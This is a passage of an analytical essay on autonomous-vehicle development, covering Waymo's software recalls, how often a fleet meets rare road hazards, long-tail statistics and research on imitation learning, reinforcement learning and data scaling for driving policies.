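Waymo carries out a recall by writing a correction and sending it to its cars, which don't have to visit a workshop. In three of the four cases below, it had updated every car before it filed the notice. The filings give dates precise enough to time the process. They are the school-bus notice and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) on a towed pickup truck, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones.

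| Fault | Cars | First event in the series | Every car updated | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 |
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 |
| Entering a flooded fast road | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Restricted the same day; repair unfinished on 6 May | |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 |

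The number of cars hardly affects how long a correction takes to install. Waymo took 23 days to install the pickup correction on 444 cars, over Christmas, and 12 days to install the school-bus correction on nearly seven times as many. Most of the delay comes from finding the cause, writing the change and checking it. No employer could retrain 3,000 human drivers in 12 days and be sure that each had learned the correction.

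The flood case shows that a company can restrict where its cars go faster than it can fix how they drive. An empty Waymo car detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep every car away from places where such a flood was likely. More than two weeks later, it was still developing a fix that would let the cars deal with the water properly.

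These delays are far too short to explain a wait of seventeen years. The slowest complete repair in the table took 79 days, and a company could complete about 78 rounds of that length in that time. This comparison favors premise 1, because all four cases are repairs to a system that already worked, and a new ability takes longer. But copying the policy to every car did not hold driverless service back.

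### A fault is in every car

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, towing a pickup that faced backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane mispredicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup from behind. According to the notice to NHTSA, both cars were moving only slightly faster than the truck, and nobody was hurt.

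If one human driver in a hundred would have misjudged that pickup and hit it, the chance that two drivers picked at random would both have done so is one in ten thousand. When two cars run the same policy and one fails, the other will very likely fail in the same conditions. The first car had already recorded its failure when the second arrived minutes later, but turning a recording into a correction takes weeks.

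On a single day in April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures, but that measure evidently didn't cover cones in the Bay Area. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars there drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard. Shared faults can also affect many cars at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights.

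Companies therefore release new software to a few cars at a time, and premise 1 works more slowly in practice than Musk's remark suggests. A bad update does more harm in a larger fleet, so a larger fleet calls for more checking before each update is copied to all its cars.

### A repair may not hold

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. Waymo's software had long included rules for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, an update meant to improve the software changed how it predicted what other road users were about to do. Combined with the older rules, this change put a new fault into 3,067 cars. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way.

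Austin's school bus drivers had not reported Waymo cars passing their buses, but after one passed a bus in Atlanta, the Austin school district reviewed video from its bus cameras and found a series of cases (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Waymo's monitoring had flagged a first event on 22 September, and its engineers traced the cause in October. On 5 November the company told the district that the correction was in place.

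The district counted five more violations after that letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which the last cars received on 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different makers for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations came after the tests, when every car had the update. Waymo announced the recall that month, and Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations.

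Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault in its recall notice, all from between 25 September and 14 November. So about half of the district's cases either drew no citation or had some other cause. One case with another cause was recorded on video on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, ahead of every other vehicle, and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out (National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). No crash followed, and the investigation was still open when the board published its account in March.

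Austin is an exception to Templeton's rule that a mistake, once fixed, generally stays fixed. Waymo's engineers removed one cause of the mistake in November, but it recurred when a remote worker misread a picture, and a company can't correct a worker's judgement with a software update. Waymo said its performance had materially improved since the November update. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the safety researcher Koopman, criticises that statement as dismissing a danger to children that the company had already failed to remove. Waymo and Koopman could both be right. Only a handful of the 24 cases came after the update had reached every car, but the numbers are too small to show how far the rate fell.

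Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The district's figures partly support him. Illegal passings of its buses fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after it put cameras on them, and its transport director attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders. But 7,000 is still a lot, and five other vehicles drove past the same bus on 12 January. Tickets change one driver's habits at a time, while Waymo has only one policy to correct. But until Waymo finishes correcting it, every one of its cars can repeat the mistake.

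## How often a fleet meets rare situations

Waymo's cars meet school buses every weekday morning, so the fault in how they handled the buses showed up within weeks. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a large enough fleet will also record hazards that any one car almost never meets. For a single hazard, simple arithmetic can test this claim. It was close to false for Google's fleet in 2015 and is close to true for Waymo's today. For all hazards together, whether it holds depends on how many kinds there are, which nobody knows.

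### Waiting for one hazard

Suppose a car has the same small chance of meeting a certain hazard on every mile, and meets it once every M miles on average. The chance that a fleet has met the hazard at least once after driving m miles in total is 1 − e^(−m/M), where e is about 2.718. After M miles that chance is only 63%, because some fleets will have met the hazard two or three times and others not at all. It takes about 3 × M miles to reach 95%.

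The table compares one American adult driving 13,000 miles a year, Google's fleet in 2015 driving 12,500 miles a week (the midpoint of its 10,000 to 15,000 range), and Waymo's fleet driving the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March.

| | One in a million miles: average wait | Chance of meeting it within a year | One in 100 million miles: average wait | Chance of meeting it within a year |
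|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | 77 years | 1.3% | 7,700 years | 0.013% |
| Google's fleet, 2015 | 80 weeks | 48% | 154 years | 0.65% |
| Waymo's fleet, 2026 | 42 hours | nearly 100% | 25 weeks | 88% |

Waymo equates 170 million miles with 200 human lifetimes of driving, or about 850,000 miles per lifetime. Over that distance, 57% of drivers will meet a hazard that occurs on average once every million miles, and fewer than one in a hundred will meet one that occurs once every 100 million miles.

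Google's fleet drove fifty times as far as one person, but still too little to meet many rare hazards. By the end of January 2016 it had logged 1.42 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, and its test drivers had driven another 989,000 by hand (Google, 2016). On the autonomous miles alone, there was a 24% chance that the fleet had never met a given hazard that occurs on average once per million miles. If there were a hundred such hazards, about 24 would have been missing from the pooled experience, as would nearly all hazards that occur once per 100 million miles.

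Waymo's fleet now meets a hazard that occurs once per million miles about four times a week, but this is recent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 7.14 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by October 2023. Over that distance, the chance of having met a particular hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles is 7%. The chance is 20% over the 22 million miles that Waymo (2024) reported through June 2024, and 93% over the 271 million through June 2026. Counting Waymo's supervised miles would raise the earlier percentages somewhat.

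The chance of meeting a rare situation varies from mile to mile, depending on where and how a car drives. At the start of 2016, 41 of Google's 55 cars drove in Mountain View, California, and the other 14 in Austin. Most were prototypes that Google limited to 25 mph (Urmson, 2015, *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*), so they could not encounter freeway hazards. Pooling the cars' recordings mostly added more drives down the same streets. Waymo says the five markets in its published mileage get no appreciable snow. Another 100 million miles there would add almost no experience of driving on it.

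### Ever more kinds of hazard

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk to a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a fleet runs into an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the 1,000 surprises are nearly all different. Fixing every one of them removes only 1% of the kinds and increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

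Google's 2015 fleet would have needed about 1,500 years to drive a billion miles, while Waymo's present fleet would need just under five. In the scenario with 100,000 kinds of rare situation, Waymo's fleet would need 480 years to meet a typical kind once.

Surprises are equally frequent in both of Koopman's examples, so a company can't use their rate to tell which one it resembles. It can instead count how often each kind has occurred. The share of all recorded surprises whose kind has come up exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That share is close to zero in the example with 100 kinds and about 99% in the one with 100,000.

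Roads have both common and rare hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that each group of hazards is ten times rarer than the group above it and has ten times as many kinds.

| Kinds in the group | Each kind met once in | Encounters per million miles, whole group | Waymo's average wait for one particular kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million miles | 10 | 42 hours |
| 100 | 10 million miles | 10 | 2.5 weeks |
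| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 10 | 25 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 10 | 4.8 years |

If engineers fix the ten most common kinds of hazard, they remove a quarter of all encounters. Removing the next quarter takes 100 fixes, the third 1,000, and the last 10,000. As they fix the common hazards, a growing share of the remaining encounters involves kinds that the fleet has seen once or never. This pattern is known as the long tail, and statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

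The result depends heavily on how fast the number of kinds grows from one group to the next. If each group had only three times as many kinds as the group above it, fixing the ten most common kinds would remove 70% of encounters, and the rarer ones would soon stop mattering. Koopman suspected the heavy-tailed case, in which rare kinds keep mattering. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a company that relies on driving and fixing failures might then never reach acceptable safety, and that a car also needs a way to notice that it has met a surprise. By 2026 he was more certain. He wrote in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many such cases to catch them all, and that catching enough of them was easily a decade away.

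That forecast looks too pessimistic for the places where Waymo already drives, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers do. A heavy tail may still exist there but carry less risk than human carelessness. Koopman's claim that more cars in more cities will meet more rare situations is better supported.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when a fleet has recorded them, and they think the shape of the tail is a side issue. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections computed from a batch of examples. Suppose a fraction p of the examples contain a safety-critical event, and the corrections from the rest cancel out on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the average, a measure of that noise, is then at least 1/p times what it would be if engineers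 counted only the critical examples. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce corrections of about the same size, which is roughly true early in training.

With one critical example in a million, the variance is a million times larger and the typical error a thousand times larger. Liu and Feng say that existing methods for unbalanced data work for ratios up to about 1,000 to one, whereas the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one. A company therefore has to both record the falling scooter and find it among its recordings, and the triggers that determine what a car saves matter about as much as the miles it drives. Choosing what to save is also hard because crashes alone are not enough. As Liu and Feng (2022) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, the network also needs the near misses in which the car did the right thing.

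### Rare, unseen and dangerous

People in the industry call a situation an edge case when it is rare, missing from the training data, or dangerous, but a situation can be one of these without being the others. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is dangerous and fairly rare for any one driver, but Waymo's fleet encounters this regularly. People in bright yellow clothing are common, but an early perception system that Koopman's team tested had trouble detecting them, apparently because it had been trained without rain or construction zones. A tumbleweed the size of a car is rare, probably absent from most training data, and much less dangerous than either.

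Some situations are new only because they combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both arrangements for the car to learn the difference.

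Tech Brew (2026) noted in February that many robotaxi failures, including Waymo's with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases. Koopman defines the term more broadly, as anything under-represented in the training data, and concludes that every mistake an automated car makes is an edge case unless an equipment defect caused it. I find this definition too broad to be useful here, because Waymo traced its school-bus fault to an update that interacted badly with older rules, and more recordings of buses might not have prevented it.

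The waiting-time formula accounts only for how rare a situation is. More miles expose a fleet to a new situation only if it occurs where the fleet drives, and they do little about a common situation that the software mishandles for some other reason. Even very rare hazards matter. Liu and Feng put the human rate at roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. A robotaxi that otherwise drove perfectly would match that rate if it met one kind of hazard that seldom and the hazard killed someone every time.

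### The march of nines

Karpathy's "march of nines", the rule that each further nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work, describes the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view. He based the rule on his experience at Tesla, but gave Patel no measurements and did not specify whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. The rule does not give the number of miles each nine needs, and the figures below are derived separately.

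Russell Ong, who works for the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that carmakers had once hoped 99.9% would be enough but had learned that they need closer to 99.997%. By Karpathy's rule, those extra one and a half or so nines take half as much work as the first three did. But failures at 99.997% are 33 times rarer, so a fleet that relies on driving to find them has to drive 33 times as far to see the same number.

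Suppose engineers need to see 30 failures to find the causes they must fix to make failures ten times rarer. If the car fails once in 10,000 miles, 30 failures take 300,000 miles, or 24 weeks at the rate Google's cars drove in 2015. At the same rate of driving, 30 failures would take 4.6 years if the car fails once in 100,000 miles, and 46 years if it fails once in a million. Waymo's present fleet would drive all three distances in under nine weeks, but it would need almost a year and a half to see 30 failures at one in 10 million miles, and 14 years at one in 100 million.

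Nines that take equal work therefore take equal time only if the fleet grows about tenfold with each one. At Karpathy's rough pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, the fleet's mileage would have to double every six to nine months. Waymo's total driverless mileage doubled every five to eight months between October 2023 and March 2026, which is about fast enough, although Karpathy's estimate comes from a different company.

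Companies can also learn from events milder than crashes. In the California reports for 2021 that Liu and Feng used, test drivers took over, or the software handed back control, about once every 50,000 miles. That is about 2,000 times as often as human drivers have fatal crashes, so a company that studies takeovers gets evidence far sooner, though many takeovers turn out to be harmless. Liu and Feng observe that as cars get safer, they have fewer safety-critical events to learn from.

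### A loop that safety slows down

A company could meet rare situations sooner by putting thousands of driverless cars on the road at once, but their software would still fail too often. Safety therefore limits how much larger each round can be than the last in the loop of driving and data collection that Narayanan and Kapoor described for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

A simple model shows how the limit affects the timeline. Suppose a company drives 1,000 driverless miles in the first half of 2018, shortly after Waymo began testing with nobody at the wheel, and then limits itself to doubling its mileage from one half-year to the next. After n half-years, its total is 1,000 × (2^n − 1). The starting figure makes the total pass a million miles when Waymo's did, so only the later rows test the model.

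| Through | Model's total | Waymo's published total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 3,000 | |
| December 2020 | 63,000 | |
| December 2022 | 1.02 million | 1 million (January 2023) |
| June 2024 | 8.2 million | 22 million |
| June 2025 | 33 million | 96 million |
| June 2026 | 131 million | 271 million |

In this model, a company takes five years to drive its first million miles and three and a half more to drive the next 130 million, following the same rule throughout. If it could triple its miles each round, it would reach the first million in three and a half years. Starting with ten times as many miles would save only about 20 months, so the size of the starting fleet matters less than how much the company is willing to scale up each round.

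Waymo's total grew faster than in the model in 2023 and the first half of 2024, rising 22-fold in 17 months. It grew at about the model's rate for the next year, then more slowly, rising 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026 against the model's fourfold. Some of that gap arises because the published total leaves out the cities that opened in 2026. The early growth may have been so fast because the limit loosens once a company is confident that its cars crash less than human drivers do, since more driving then no longer means more harm.

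The fit is weak evidence that safety set the pace, since steady growth in cars or permits would produce a similar curve. The size of Waymo's fleet is better evidence. Waymo had about 600 cars in 2020, which could have driven a million miles in under two weeks at the roughly 1,000 miles a week each of its cars now covers. It took until January 2023 to reach its first million driverless miles, so a shortage of cars did not hold it back. The remaining explanations are its own caution, permits and the software.

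### Staged and simulated hazards

Engineers can stage a rare hazard on a test track or generate it in a simulator instead of waiting for a fleet to meet it. Google was doing both by 2016, when its simulator covered three million miles a day, more than a thousand times what its cars drove on the road. At that rate, a simulator covers 100 million miles in 33 days.

Simulated miles were not as good as real ones, or the wait for robotaxis would have ended a decade ago. Many of Google's were replays and variations of drives that its cars had already recorded, which add little about hazards the cars had never met. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulators and closed courses test only what somebody has thought of. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) added what software testers call the pesticide paradox: fixing a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the faults those tests can find. Austin's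 staged trials with seven school buses fit the pattern, since Waymo cars illegally passed more buses afterwards.

Simulation helps with hazards that engineers can describe. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly et al. (2018) made dangerous traffic behaviour more frequent in a simulated highway scenario, then corrected mathematically for the increase. This let them estimate the probability of a crash 2 to 20 times faster than by sampling ordinary traffic at random. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the traffic model, and Liu and Feng report that many such methods can handle only short scenes with a few moving road users.

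Waymo's newest simulator weakens Koopman's objection. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can draw on footage of things Waymo's cars never encountered. Engineers can describe a tornado or an elephant in words and get matching camera and lidar data. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, and that footage can contain hazards no engineer had imagined.

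Being able to generate a hazard doesn't mean that the cars can handle it. The scenes that Waymo published in February 2026 included a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. In April, one of its cars drove into a flood, which led to a recall. The scene was only a demonstration and may never have been used to train the driving policy, but Waymo didn't need to encounter a flood to know that roads flood.

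Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they cope with most situations they have never met. Software that generalised as well would need far fewer encounters with rare situations. Patel suggested to Karpathy that current AI models already have enough common sense to respond to someone waving a car down the road without being trained on it. Karpathy doubted how much of that ability models have without specific training, and said they still have many gaps to fill.

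## What learning methods could extract from the data

A company that has recorded a falling scooter still has to turn the recording into better driving, which Premise 3 assumes it can do. Until about 2020, the published methods for doing this were weak, and the software that chose how a car should move learned very little from recordings.

### Decisions written by hand

Neural networks have steered vehicles since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small one to follow a road from camera and laser images. But following a road is a narrow skill, and the teams that competed in DARPA's mock town in 2007 mostly wrote the rules for their vehicles' decisions by hand. An engineer might specify that the car waits at a four-way stop until every vehicle that got there first has gone. A planning program then scores many possible paths by adding up penalties, also chosen by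 engineers, for things such as hard braking or passing close to a cyclist, and picks the path with the lowest total.

Google's project began with people from those teams, and most robotaxi developers kept this division of labour through much of the 2010s. They used machine learning for perception, where more labelled pictures of pedestrians make the software better at finding them. More miles did not improve the decisions in the same way, because an engineer had to find the rule or penalty behind a recorded bad decision, change it, and check that the change hadn't spoiled the car's behaviour somewhere else. A fleet twice the size would have recorded twice as many bad decisions for the same engineers to work through.

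Engineers can read hand-written rules and use them to forbid a car to enter a junction on red, which is hard to guarantee with a neural network. But with such rules, one car's experience could improve the other cars' decisions only after someone had understood it.

### Why copying good drivers goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a driving policy to do what human drivers did in recorded situations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs what the car's sensors or perception software reported at some moment with what the human did next. A training program adjusts the policy until its outputs match the human's actions as closely as possible. Every mile driven by a competent human can therefore be used for training, and nobody has to write driving rules by hand.

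A cloned policy tends to fail once it leaves the path the human took. Test drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few cases of a car drifting towards the kerb. When the policy makes a small steering error, it enters a situation for which it has few examples, and its next error is likely to be larger. A policy with a tiny error rate on recordings can therefore drive very badly. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and errs once in a thousand. Over a one-minute drive, it has a 45% chance of making at least one error. If it corrects every error at the next decision, it spends an average of 0.06 seconds of that minute off course. If it never recovers, the average is about 15 seconds.

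One remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action it should have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. A company can't let a half-trained policy drive off course on public roads to collect this data, so it needs a good simulator and usually an expert program.

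Policies also learn correlations instead of causes. A network that receives the car's recent motion as input may learn to stop at stop signs only when the car is already slowing down. This works on recordings, because the human driver has already begun to brake. When the network is driving, it never starts to brake, so the car runs the sign.

### Three tests of imitation, 2018 to 2022

The stop-sign example comes from Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 30 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Other software handled perception, which made the network's task easier. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, 80 metres square, showing the road, the traffic lights, the intended route and a box for every road user, and predicted the car's path over the next two seconds. Even so, with plain imitation the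 simulated car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them.

ChauffeurNet made three main changes to plain imitation of recorded driving. It hid the car's past motion in half of the examples, so that the network had to learn to stop from other cues. It also displaced recorded paths by up to half a metre and turned the car by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back, which gave the network examples of recovery that no test driver had produced. Finally, it added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road, and in a random half of the examples it switched off the imitation score so that only the penalties and related measures counted.

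The full version collided in two of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car. Every version that lacked one or more of the changes collided in about half. When the test began with the car out of position on a bend, the plain version recovered in none of 20 cases and the full version in all of them. Waymo then used the full version in place of the usual planner on a real car, and it handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues still judged it "not yet fully competitive" with conventional planning, and expected practice in simulation to be the key to handling rare and highly interactive situations.

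The experiments also showed that open-loop testing, a common method, was misleading. An open-loop test compares a policy's predictions with a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the policy's actions change what happens next. The plain version matched the recorded human paths more closely than the full version but drove far worse, so a team choosing between them by the cheaper open-loop test would have picked the wrong one.

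In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program in a simulated town, then ran them on trips through empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. Most of the best results came from policies trained on only 10 hours. In the training town, their policy completed 97% of trips on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic, compared with 90% and 24% in an unfamiliar town with new weather.

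A car standing at a red light nearly always stays still from one moment to the next, so the policies learned that a stationary car should remain stationary, and some never started moving again. These failures became more common as the training data grew. Success rates also varied by up to 42% between training runs that differed only in their random initialization and the order of the examples.

The training town had 2.9 kilometres of road, so hours 11 to 100 mostly repeated the first ten. The experiment is good evidence that more of the same driving adds little, but much weaker evidence about a fleet in several cities. Later studies with real and more varied recordings found that more data helps, though each addition helps less than the one before.

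Waymo tried having a driving policy practise in simulation, as Bansal and colleagues had recommended. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and a formula rewards or penalises the results. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their formula penalised only closeness to other road users and to the road edge, and the policy learned the rest of normal driving through imitation. To find hard cases, they trained a second model to estimate how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in each ten-second scene.

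The table shows how four policies did after training on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route compared with the human's.

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
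| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning failed 38% less often on the hardest scenes than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all scenes it did slightly worse than that method and covered less ground, so some of the gain on hard scenes may come from more timid driving. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration.

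The simulator's other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so they sometimes hit the combined policy's car when it was in a different place from the original car. Lu and colleagues traced 15 of the 40 failures they examined for that policy to this flaw. Reinforcement learning after imitation has since become common. It improved two of the entries that outside teams submitted to Waymo's 2025 driving challenge, and Xu and colleagues found that it works best when the reward matches the measure used for judging.

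### Waymo's scaling study

The policies of 2018 and 2022 learned from small samples of what Waymo had recorded. In June 2025 Baniodeh and colleagues reported results from models trained on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's test drivers, about 310 times as many hours as ChauffeurNet had used. The models predicted, step by step, how eight road users in a scene would move together, much as a language model predicts the next word. The team did not train a policy directly.

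They scored each model by its loss, a measure that falls as the model gives higher probability to what the road users actually did. They assumed that the loss depends on the model's size and its training data as follows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training examples. A, B, α and β are constants to fit. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E remains no matter how large the model and dataset become, because a driver in a given position might either brake or change lanes, and no model can predict with certainty which.

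The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute, the total amount of arithmetic in training. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model can process fewer examples. A model that is too small can't represent the driving in the data, and one that is too large trains on too few examples, so the loss is lowest at some size in between. The best size grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, a company should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers write that the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data, which means that if the data double, the model should become roughly 2.7 times as large.

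The best loss at each level fell smoothly but began to flatten out. A power law plus a constant fitted the results much better than a power law alone. The constant could mean that the models were getting close to the real unpredictability of human drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues put more weight on their limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified input, which leaves out details such as a pedestrian's glance. If they are right, the flattening is weak evidence of how good a policy trained on recordings can become.

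Models with lower loss also drove better. The researchers briefly trained each model further to follow a route, then tested it in 30-second simulated scenes where some road users replayed recordings and others could react. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, chose one based on its closeness to the average of the rest and an adjustable preference for making progress, and followed it for a tenth of a second. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, along a curve of the same shape as the loss curve.

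This need not contradict Bansal's warning about open-loop tests, because Bansal and colleagues compared policies with different training goals, whereas the scaling study took one design and changed only the amount of compute and data and the size of the model. The test measures resemblance to a human driver, and a car can fail by dawdling as well as by crashing, so the curve is not a crash rate. The scaling researchers also caution that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a law for any of the driving measures.

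At equal training compute, the best driving model had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful. After thousands of examples of a car going straight on a clear road, another one adds very little. The training data must therefore cover an enormous number of miles to include enough turns, merges and evasions, but a fairly small network can represent what the data contains. They also suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language and more reasoning about space, but they tested neither explanation.

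A last experiment tested how much a model can learn from the other drivers that a car records. The researchers trained some models without the Waymo car's own path, then measured how well they predicted it. To reach the same loss, these models needed ten miles of data for every two or three miles needed by models trained with the test driver's path included.

Driverless cars no longer produce human demonstrations, but they keep recording the people around them. If observed miles are as useful as the study suggests, the 4 million driverless miles that Waymo's fleet covers in a week would be worth roughly a million demonstrated miles for training, and the fleet would match the study's dataset in five to seven weeks. This estimate is rough because every observed mile in the study came from Waymo's own cars with test drivers at the wheel, which made the observed and demonstrated driving more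 alike than they would be if the observations came from a different platform.

### Choosing what to learn from

If a model learns little from most driving, selecting useful examples should work better than adding more. Lu and colleagues had already seen this on the hardest scenes, where behaviour cloning failed 9.7% of the time after training on 6.4 million scenes of all kinds, but 5.8% after training on 400,000 of the hardest.

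In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how a driving model's error changed with the amount of training data. They trained the same design on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded clips, the full set covering over 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's fell in proportion to the number of clips to the power −0.188. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

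Another experiment kept the total at 2 million clips but increased the number showing one badly handled situation, joining a fast main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569. This cut the error there by about a quarter. By the general formula, cutting the average error by a quarter would take more than 7 million additional clips. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one concerns a single situation and the other all driving, but the gap is very large.

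In closed-loop tests by Zheng and colleagues, the simulated cars kept getting better at following routes and making progress as the training data grew, but their safety and comfort scores rose fast at first and slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. Zheng and colleagues also warn that their open-loop and closed-loop results did not fully match. Baniodeh and colleagues saw no such early slowdown, perhaps because they enlarged the model along with the data.

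In one experiment, researchers removed every clip of cars steering round an obstacle at motorway speed and trained a driving policy on the rest. With 50,000 clips, the policy did poorly on the missing situation, but with 2 million it did better there than on some similar situations it had trained on. It had evidently combined fast driving with steering round obstacles at low speed. A fleet may therefore not need to record every rare combination of familiar situations if it has enough examples of each part.

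Choosing examples also takes work. To build Waymo's public collection of rare scenes, Xu and colleagues searched the logs using a language model and rules such as "debris in the car's path". In a trial on 6.4 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of the results.

### Methods or miles before 2020

ChauffeurNet, Waymo's 2018 paper on learning to drive by imitation, used 60 days (1,440 hours) of human driving, or about 18,000 miles at the average speed in Waymo's later dataset. Google's test drivers had driven 989,000 miles by hand by January 2016, so the company's archive held more than fifty times as much human driving as the researchers used. When imitation fell short, they changed the training method instead of adding recordings. This suggests that training methods limited learned driving decisions more than the amount of data did.

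Using more of its archive earlier could not have helped Waymo much without a network able to learn from it. The 2025 study shows that imitation keeps improving at several hundred times ChauffeurNet's scale, but that improvement also required larger models and much more compute. The study's models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that motion prediction researchers took up around 2020. And as long as engineers wrote the car's decisions by hand, they would have used extra miles mainly to improve perception and find faults.

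The evidence comes from published research, which may differ from what the cars were running. Driverless service was possible even with weak learning methods. Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs 22 months after Bansal and colleagues published their paper, so its planner, whatever its mixture of rules and learning, was good enough for wide, quiet streets. The lack of a better method probably mattered more in places like San Francisco, where a planner has to handle many more kinds of behaviour and each one meant more work for engineers.

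With better methods, data can become the limit again. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on the much smaller set of recordings that Waymo has made public. When they increased the model size from 5.3 million to 11.6 million parameters, the loss kept falling on the training scenes but rose slightly on unseen ones, a sign that the larger model was memorising. Waymo's own researchers had a far larger dataset and could train models ten times that size.

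### Practice against copies of itself

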